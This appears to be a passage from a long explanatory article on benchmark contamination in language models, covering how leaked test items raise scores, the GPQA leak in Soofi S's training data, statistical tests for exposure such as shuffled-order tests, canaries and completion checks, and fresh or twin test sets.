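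The dose is realistic for one item but probably not for a whole benchmark. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training set, whereas the search had found none in Olmo 3's real data. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are among the most common programming exercises, so harder benchmarks would presumably have fewer duplicates.

Many of the MBPP duplicates have a shared cause, because the people who wrote the benchmark and the people who wrote the training text drew on the same stock of exercises. Someone can write a function that flattens a list without having seen MBPP, and a programmer who had written one before would not be cheating. Leakage is therefore the wrong word for gains on these problems.

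The answers to the unseen MuSR mysteries did not reach the model in this experiment, but these mysteries share a different cause with the training data. The same program, using the same prompts, generated both halves of the benchmark, and a model can learn how that program's stories tend to reveal the murderer. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their evidence for the lack of improvement on related benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control benchmark, TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so it might have become somewhat better at detection without the control showing it. On MBPP, the reworded copies raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks more like learning to program.

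The held-out gains therefore matter most when people use a benchmark as a proxy for something broader. After such training, a high MuSR score is still good evidence that the model can solve MuSR mysteries, but much weaker evidence that it can reason from clues in general. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may now aim to cover every common task in training. If developers succeed, the model is still useful, but its scores are little evidence of how well it would do on tasks that nobody covered.

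### How much a leak is worth

Researchers also disagree about whether a leak of exact copies changes the score at all when it is of the usual size. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that it often does not. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with the correct answers, at random points in the training data. Some groups of questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions, so the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions measures the effect of the leak.

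The effect depended on how much other text the model was trained on. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. At that amount, four copies raised the accuracy of a model with 774 million parameters from 49% to 65%, and 144 copies raised it to 96%. But developers now usually train for much longer. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

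Bordt and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When they inserted all the copies early and then trained the small model on five more Chinchilla amounts of fresh text, even 144 copies no longer made a difference to accuracy. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier and larger model from the Allen Institute. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, though about 2 points persisted on two of the benchmarks.

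*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and confirmed that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training. However, 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after five more Chinchilla amounts of training data. So did the smallest number of copies, but the numbers in between did not. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed in difficulty from the start. Such differences make an effect of a point or two hard to measure.

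Forgetting also takes time. Bordt and colleagues calculate from the training settings of Meta's Llama 3 405B that the model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. That doesn't mean it would have forgotten a leak in the last 10%. Developers tend to save curated questions and answers for the final stages of training, and the ZebraLogic copies were in one of those stages.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test on which the model has to write out its answer. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters, and at each size they trained a separate model for each number of copies of the MATH test set (5,000 competition problems) in the training data, from 0 to 3,162. Accuracy stayed near that of the models trained on no copies up to ten copies, then rose steeply at around 100, which for the largest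 model is about 2% of its training data.

Accuracy may be too coarse to show a small leak. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference solutions. Almost all the models trained on data with even one copy of the test reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a model trained without the test but with unlimited computing power. That limit is extrapolated from five small models, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks, but it suggests that a single copy has a detectable effect on loss.

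The memorisation was also fragile. Sampling words more randomly cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong word can derail a memorised solution. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. A difference in ability can explain the apparent conflict with the MuSR result. The clean models in this experiment solved almost none of the problems, and a model that cannot do the mathematics can do little with a copied solution except repeat it. Olmo 3, by contrast, was a capable model learning from worked reasoning.

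*The Contamination Paradox* tries to reconcile the large effects with the small ones. It proposes that how much of a test a model memorises depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. The effect would then depend on the test's share of the training data, not the number of copies. Fresh text lowers that share, which fits the fading that Bordt and colleagues saw.

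Measurements on the Hubble models, which researchers trained with known numbers of copies of test items, also fit this account. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to small numbers of copies after training on 100 billion tokens than after 500 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, 25 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, showed large effects only with many copies. Long training therefore does not cancel a leak if there are enough copies.

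The type of test matters, as well as dose and model size. In a 350-million-parameter model trained by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of the questions, at most about 0.03% of the training data, raised the score by 11 points. In a 344-million-parameter model trained by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten copies of MATH made up about 0.2% of the data and had almost no effect on accuracy. The first model only had to rank the right answer above a few short alternatives, while the second had to produce a whole solution.

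### GPQA under the label "train"

In a case from July 2026, a model's late-stage training data included reworded test questions. The model was Soofi S, an open German–English model with about 30 billion parameters, built by a German consortium. Its developers trained it in the final stages on QA-base, a dataset they had designed to contain reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, disclose that QA-base also contained reworded questions from GPQA, in English and machine-translated German. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and the reworded questions included some from its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

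GPQA has no training questions. The whole test was released as a single file set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected data by that label. A 13-gram search would probably have missed most of the reworded English questions and all of the German ones. People outside the project found these questions soon after the release by reading the published dataset.

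The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage and noticed nothing odd. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a jump when the contaminated data came in. Over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Without a second run on clean data, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point GPQA rise came from the leak. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. They then checked the rest of QA-base and found the same labelling error for three other benchmarks, none of which they had used in their evaluation.

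Removing GPQA still leaves it unclear how to interpret the scores on the 25 benchmarks that QA-base was meant to cover. Developers generally consider it fair to train on a benchmark's training questions, and doing so leaks no test answers if the training and test sets are properly separate. But training on reworded questions from one half of MuSR raised scores on the other half by about 20 points, so a model trained this way may have an advantage over one that was not, even on test questions it has never seen.

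## Testing a finished model for signs of exposure, from 2023

Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because its developers had published the data. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so an evaluator who suspects a leak in one of their models can only query the finished model and look for behaviour that would be unlikely if it had never seen the test. The main difficulty is knowing how an unexposed model would behave.

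### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a test for one kind of leak. It uses the order of a benchmark's questions, which has nothing to do with ability. Only a model trained on the benchmark's file could have learned which question follows which.

The evaluator joins the questions into one long text in their published order and obtains its log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. The evaluator then shuffles the questions many times and does the same for each shuffle. The p-value is

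p = (shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (all shuffles + 1)

If the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. For a model that never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it comes first 1% of the time.

This holds only if the benchmark is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its questions was equally likely before publication. Fisher could guarantee the equivalent for the tea cups because the experimenter drew their order at random, but a benchmark's order depends on whoever arranged the file. If the questions are sorted by topic, each question about photosynthesis makes the next one easier to predict, and a model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen it. Oren and colleagues therefore ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions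 before release and to say that they did.

With an exchangeable benchmark, the test also rules out most shared causes. If the model and the benchmark's author both learned from the same encyclopedia, the questions become more probable in every order, so the comparison between orders doesn't change. An exception would be a benchmark that keeps the order of an exam or textbook the model has read.

With n shuffles, the p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), so strong evidence needs a great deal of computation. Oren and colleagues' second version avoids this limit. It cuts a benchmark of 1,000 questions into, say, 50 blocks of 20, and shuffles only within blocks. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. Without exposure, the expected difference is zero. A t-test checks whether the mean difference across blocks is higher than zero,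 so a small advantage that recurs in most blocks can be strong evidence.

To see how sensitive the test was, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The second version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The first version would have needed about 50 billion shuffles to match that. Neither version detected the three sets that appeared once (the second version's p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). In another experiment, with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four. Bordt and colleagues found that four copies can be enough to raise a score.

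Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of exposure. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. This result remains narrowly significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 31 tests they reported on these models, but they treat it as borderline because nobody can count all the analyses they might have run. BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, served as a negative control and gave no significant result on the seven benchmarks they tested as a whole.

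MMLU consists of 57 separate files. The test flagged 14 of them in BioMedLM or GPT-2, although neither model can have seen MMLU. With a 5% threshold, chance would account for about six. Oren and colleagues suspected that the 14 files were not exchangeable and dropped them. The other 43 gave p-values of 0.014 for Meta's LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. The researchers present these as a hint of contamination, not proof, because they had chosen which files to keep by looking at test results.

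The test also misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order of the questions. A forum post about a single question doesn't reveal which question came next, and neither does a translation of scattered items like the one in Soofi S's data. For the same reason, the test cannot detect semantic duplicates. It also needs log probabilities, so it cannot be used on a model that returns only text.

### Membership inference and its missing baseline

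Membership inference is testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text and reports exposure if the loss is low. This works badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. Any competent model has a low loss on a nursery rhyme and a high loss on a list of random digits, whether or not it trained on them.

A model's loss on a text is evidence of training if it is low for that particular text. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the strongest methods check this by training many reference models without the text and recording their losses on it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on one passage and 3.0 on another, while the reference models average 2.1 and 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each. The first loss is half a standard deviation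 below the average, which is almost no evidence either way. The second is five standard deviations below, which is strong evidence that the model was trained on that passage, even though the loss is higher.

Nobody can train dozens of reference copies of a leading commercial model. Rita and colleagues instead query the one available model on examples similar to the one being tested. This assumes that the model responds to a similar, unseen example in roughly the same way it would have responded to the tested example if it had not been trained on it. They tested the method only on image classifiers.

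A popular alternative for language models is to compare the model's loss on articles from before its training cutoff, which may be in the training data, with its loss on later articles, which cannot be. If the loss is lower on the older articles, the researcher infers that the model trained on them.

But old and new articles differ in more than whether a model was trained on them. A 2014 article about a hurricane near Hawaii mentions people, places and events that also appear in thousands of other pages, some of which will be in the model's training data. A 2023 article about a referendum may mention politicians and parties that are absent from the training data of a model with an earlier cutoff. The model will predict the first article more easily even if it was trained on neither. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*,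 cite earlier work in which three of them showed that the old and new texts in common test collections are easy to tell apart without any evidence of training. A detector can therefore score well on such a collection by recognising when a text was written.

### A null hypothesis that nobody can sample

Zhang and colleagues argue that better comparison texts will not solve the problem. In the case they consider, a newspaper or author trying to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on their work must show that the test has a low false positive rate. That requires saying what the model would have been like if it had not been trained on that work.

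To define the test's false positive rate, suppose the developer has collected a dataset that includes the article, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete the article before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is the share of models trained on the reduced dataset that the test would still flag. Researchers can estimate this rate for small models by training many of them. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the rest of the dataset nor the exact training procedure, and even if they knew both, they would have to pay for the training runs. They have only the one model and can't sample others under the null hypothesis.

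Running the test on other unseen texts does not give its false positive rate for the article in question. Suppose models trained without the article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that reports exposure when the loss is below 0.5 will never flag the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but for the article it is 50%. The example is artificial, but with only one model an accuser can't show that the real case is different.

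Researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer by taking texts from just before and just after the cutoff. One team used scientific papers posted in the month before and the month after the OpenLLaMA model's cutoff, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that this only covers texts from around the cutoff, which a model is least likely to have memorised. The developer may also have downloaded the papers months earlier than the rest of the training data, in which case neither group was included. Stated cutoffs are not always accurate either, so the "unseen" group may contain texts the model has seen.

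### The ranking bound

In their solution, the owner of the data takes a set X of |X| possible texts, draws one text x from it uniformly at random, and publishes x. Once the model is finished, the owner measures its loss on every text in X and ranks the texts from lowest loss to highest. The test reports exposure if x is among the first k.

If the draw had no influence on the model, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|. To prove this, take any one model that training might have produced. It puts the texts in some order, perhaps a very peculiar one, but at most k of them can be in the first k places. The owner was equally likely to draw each text, so

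P(x is in the first k places) = (number of texts in the first k places) / |X| ≤ k/|X|

The bound is the same for every model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training might have produced. We don't need to know each model's probability or train another model. The same argument gave a match rate of 1% when a fair device picked the number from 1 to 100, but here the model's ranking takes the place of its guess.

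The bound still holds when X includes the article on which half of all models misbehave. A false accusation is quite likely if the owner happens to publish that article, but the owner was just as likely to publish any other text in X, and the bound applies to the probability of a false accusation averaged over that random choice.

The proof requires the draw to be uniform and independent of the model. Researchers had proposed comparing a model's loss on a published article with its loss on the author's unpublished drafts, but drafts usually fail the uniformity condition. The final version is normally more polished, and polished prose may be easier for a model to predict.

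Independence is harder to ensure, as Zhang and colleagues show with a hypothetical example about *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn the hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book was equally likely to be about a boy called Leo Osborne. A developer later removes every excerpt of the books from a model's training data, so the null hypothesis is true. The model will still have a much lower loss on the published text than on the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because its training data includes encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the book.

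The draw was uniform, but publishing the book changed the rest of the web, which the model learned from. To find out how the model would treat the name if Rowling had drawn the other name, someone would have to replace Harry Potter throughout the web, undo the books' effect on the popularity of the name Harry, and retrain the model.

This is a false alarm for a court asking whether the developer copied the book, but not for an evaluator whose hidden target was the hero's name. The evaluator would be right to conclude that the name had reached the model, and the source would matter little. The ranking test detects any influence of the draw on the model, direct or indirect.

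### A canary with numbers

Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing something that nobody will discuss, so that the draw doesn't spread. A random string hidden in a web page's code can serve as such a canary, because crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. Their example is a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article.

There are a billion such identifiers. Suppose the publisher draws 456-844-200, and a model's loss on it is later the 1,000th lowest of the billion. If the model was never exposed to the identifier, it would rank that high at most once in a million draws (1,000/1,000,000,000). Scoring a billion strings takes a lot of compute, so the publisher can instead compare the true identifier with 999 others drawn at random. If the true identifier has the lowest loss of the 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%.

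The ranking itself is older than the proof. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who in 2019 used it to measure how far neural networks memorise secrets in their training data. Their measure, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂|X| − log₂(rank)

The old measure of memorisation is about 19.9 bits for the identifier above. Raising 2 to the power of minus 19.9 gives back the one in a million, so the measure can be read as a p-value whenever the canary was drawn uniformly and independently.

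A model may memorise one canary too weakly for it to rank near the top, so the owner of a benchmark could put a different canary in each of ten files and count how many rank in the top 5 of 100. One top-5 rank would be unremarkable, but an unexposed model would produce four or more only about 0.1% of the time. The ten results count separately because the owner drew each canary separately, whereas Zenith's million guesses were all at the same fifteen sequences.

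A high rank shows that the file, or something copied from it, reached the model, but not that the model's score went up. An ordinary rank shows very little, since a developer can delete the string and keep the questions.

Watermarks work in a similar way for longer texts. A random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner writes the text using words from one list more often than would happen by chance. A model trained on the text picks up the same bias. Zhang and colleagues report that this bias is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

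### What a completed text shows

The other evidence Zhang and colleagues accept is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. They estimate that the false positive rate is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Completing the prompt "1 2 3 4" proves nothing because it has one obvious continuation, whereas the opening of a news story has an enormous number. The bound assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely, which they admit is a simplification, and counting the plausible continuations also takes judgement.

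Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the inference with an experiment that outsiders can't run on commercial models. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 such passages. The researchers deleted those passages from the training data and trained the model again from scratch.

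The retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the passages when the researchers deleted only exact copies from the data, and about 1% when they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage. The researchers checked a random sample of the passages the models could still complete and found near-duplicates of all of them in the data. Under the strictest deletion, the passages the models could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

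This is a smaller problem for evaluators than it appears from the 40% figure. Most of those completions did reveal exposure to a near-copy of the text, and a near-copy leaks a test question as well as an exact copy does. They would mislead only someone claiming that the model had trained on a specific document. The real false positives are completions of predictable patterns, which evaluators can largely avoid by using long, unusual passages.

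Liu and colleagues also showed how a dishonest developer could use this. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, such as part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. For one text, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, so a search for shared runs of words would have found nothing. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word after training on these copies.

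### Controls for completion tests and quizzes

Evaluators often use a partial-prompt test on benchmarks, giving the model the first part of a problem and checking whether it produces the rest. The best-known result concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. It did so for almost none of the problems published after its cutoff.

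*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often this test raises a false alarm. It tested seven open models on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. When shown the first 40% or 60% of an AIME problem, none of the models reproduced the rest exactly. When shown 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the first 80%.

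Many evaluators accept an approximate match, which produces more false alarms than requiring an exact one. They measure the match with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. With a threshold of 0.75, a 60% prompt gave false alarms on 2.1% of the competition problems overall and on 6.7% for the worst model. On MATH-500, the test flagged the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left and on 5.5% of those with at least 25.

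In a plan fixed before the main experiment, Anand predicted that stock phrases would account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for 21%. More often the start of a problem determined its ending, for example because the last words restated a quantity already defined. A good control therefore has to use the same problem. Anand compared each model with models from other families and counted a flag only if the others mostly failed to complete that problem. This reduced the flags on MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The Qwen result is therefore hard to explain by predictability. But the control also removes any problem that most of the families have memorised, so it probably underestimates exposure for a benchmark as widely copied as MATH.

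Quizzes also need a control. In one common design, the evaluator shows the model an original test item and three slightly altered copies, then asks which one appears word for word in a public dataset. A model without exposure should pick the original 25% of the time. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) used this quiz in November 2026 to check whether two commercial models had memorised the location descriptions in a geography benchmark, testing 200 of the 2,000 locations. Each description listed coordinates, an address and nearby places. They made the altered copies by changing the fifth decimal of the coordinates and moving the nearby places by 0.1 km.

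OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries, regardless of its content. Wongso and colleagues therefore put the original in each of the four positions and averaged the probabilities. The original then had the highest average probability for 47.2% of the descriptions, more than seven standard deviations above the 25% expected by chance. Many evaluators would have reported a leak based on that result.

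But the researchers had also written 200 unpublished descriptions by combining one location's address with another's nearby places, and had altered copies of those in the same way. GPT-6 Luna preferred the unaltered version of these 47.2% of the time as well. The other model, Jev-1.14, preferred the original for 38.5% of the published items and 31.0% of the unpublished ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). Something about the alterations must have made the originals stand out. The right baseline for GPT-6 Luna was 47%, which the researchers could learn only by running the control. With 200 items in each set, they could still have missed memorisation of a few percent of the descriptions.

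In a separate check on the benchmark's image questions, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher when the answer options appeared in their original order than when the researchers shuffled them. The difference could come from exposure or from the model's tendency to choose early options. Wongso and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish the two.

### Reasoning models that pass the tests

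These tests may also miss exposure. DeepSeek built its R1-Distill models by further training the Qwen2.5-Math models, including the one that could complete more than half of MATH-500. Anand found that the cross-family test flagged the R1-Distill models on only 0.2% to 3.4% of the problems. They may have kept the benefit of the exposure but lost the ability to recite the questions, although Anand notes that the data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

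Anand also cites experiments in which Han Wang and colleagues caused the leak themselves, so they knew it had happened. When models were contaminated in earlier training, a short stage of reinforcement learning hid the signs. When the researchers trained reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, the detectors did about as well as guessing.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for part of this in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. A model that reasons step by step can solve many problems whether or not it has seen them, so its answers don't show which ones it remembers. Rewording the leaked questions also defeats detectors that depend on exact wording. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH question and took the best of 16 attempts, ROUGE-L was 0.62 for the original questions and 0.27 for paraphrased ones.

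Their own test stops the model from reasoning. For open models, they begin the response with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model has to answer immediately. They repeat this with new versions of the questions that have different wording and numbers but need the same steps. Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it out, but that ability should help equally with both versions. If the model does much better on the originals, it has probably memorised their answers. The gap between leaked and clean questions widened as Lan and colleagues removed more of the reasoning.

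Replacing the numbers in a question comes closer than the completion tests to what an evaluator wants to know, because it tests for memorised answers rather than memorised wording. It works only for questions with numbers, and is reliable only if the new answers are as easy to guess as the old ones. People who write problems often choose numbers that work out neatly, and automatically substituted numbers may not. A model biased towards neat answers would then do better on the originals without having seen them.

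### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of broken tasks and contamination, and it advised other developers to do the same.

The evidence for broken tasks is more systematic. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

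To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three other models about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the real repair and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the probed model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the results. OpenAI published one example for each probed model, and the three examples are not equally convincing.

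The strongest sign of exposure comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only an identifier, it produced the changed lines of a Django repair and their line numbers, which luck or skill could hardly explain. Gemini already had the answer, but it may have learned it either from a copy of the benchmark or from the public page where a developer proposed the repair, since the identifier contains that page's number.

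GPT-5.2 had a hint that the code should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the same condition as the real repair, `if username is None or password is None`. But it put the new code two lines too early, before the code that looks for a username under another name, so some valid logins would fail, although OpenAI calls this the exact repair. A programmer who knew that file well could have written the condition from the hint, but the hint did not mention the password, so the password check makes memory more likely.

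Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word several lines, including a comment, that the repair deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were part of the library's public code, and any model that attempts the task receives them with the question. The prompt also described what the repair did. The quotation shows that the model had trained on Astropy's source code, but this example is no evidence that it knew the answer.

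As in the case Pfungst studied, the questioner knew the answer and could adjust its questions until the right response appeared. The second judge reduces the risk that the questioner led the model to the answer, but doesn't remove it. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall. It also did not run the same 15 turns on tasks that had never been public, which would have shown how often the judges wrongly found contamination. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete repair. That suggests the procedure doesn't find contamination everywhere, although SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and so harder to recite in full.

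The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved may be better evidence than the recitations. A hidden test that requires an unstated name is a little like a random target, because the question doesn't determine the answer. But the names programmers choose are far from random, so a good guesser will get some of them, and nobody has measured how many. The evidence shows that some of the models had been exposed to some answers. It isn't enough to calculate how many points the leak added, and OpenAI gave no figure.

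OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 200 of its 731 public tasks, and that human engineers found faults in 249. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In at least 23% of the tasks, the agents' review found faults other than overly lenient tests, mostly tests that reject valid solutions and descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some of these faulty ones, and the audit does not establish whether it guessed well or had seen the answers.

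## Test questions written after the model was trained, from 2023

Evaluators can rarely tell whether a model has seen a test by inspecting the finished model, so from 2023 more of them used questions written after the model was trained. An answer first written in March cannot have shaped a model whose training data ended in January, and an evaluator can know this without searching the data or guessing how a model that had not seen the test would behave.

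The argument holds only if the stated cutoff covers all the training data, the developer has not updated the model since, and the questions are new in substance as well as in date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a developer may have private access to material before it is published, so a model can be exposed to it before the public date. Later models can also train on the questions once evaluators release them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests between a few hours and a few days after each contest ends, to leave developers little time for updates.

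### Splitting scores at the cutoff

A time split compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces between May 2023 and May 2024. It labeled each problem with its contest date, and used a model's release date as the cutoff if the developer had not published one.

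DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. Mistral's coding model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, close to its training cutoff.

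Two comparisons suggest that harder problems didn't cause the drop on LeetCode. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, and scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady for all the models, including those that dropped on LeetCode. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so small monthly changes mean little, but chance cannot explain a fall from 60% to almost zero.

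*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* reanalysed a later, 1,055-problem version of the benchmark. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models whose cutoffs fell in 2025. Those newer models may have seen every problem, but their exposure should not change suddenly in 2023 or 2024, so their scores can still show whether the problems became harder at a particular date. Relative to them, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model's relative score fell significantly at any other date tested.

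### Building a twin of an old test

Many benchmarks have no stream of dated questions, but an evaluator can build a twin test set by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. It is a twin of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one GSM1k problem, someone buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the price at which to sell them to make $24.

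Researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models struggle more with large numbers.

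Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K (an earlier version of the paper reported a largest drop of 13 points). Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's had a gap at nearly every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had little or none. Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic; Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

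Leakage explains some of this pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A model derived from Mistral's had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the text a comparatively low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also raise a benchmark score even if none of its questions leaked, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

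The leading models showed no gap, perhaps because their developers filtered the data better, or perhaps because the models had seen GSM8K but had also learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems. The researchers favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Lower scores without a leak

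A drop on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. The clearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they drew candidate photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10.

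They split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptation to the old test + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is only about one point. If the main cause were adaptation, meaning that researchers had tuned their models to the old test by repeatedly checking scores on it, newer models should have lost more accuracy because they came after more rounds of tuning. But the newer, more accurate models lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered the old scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones.

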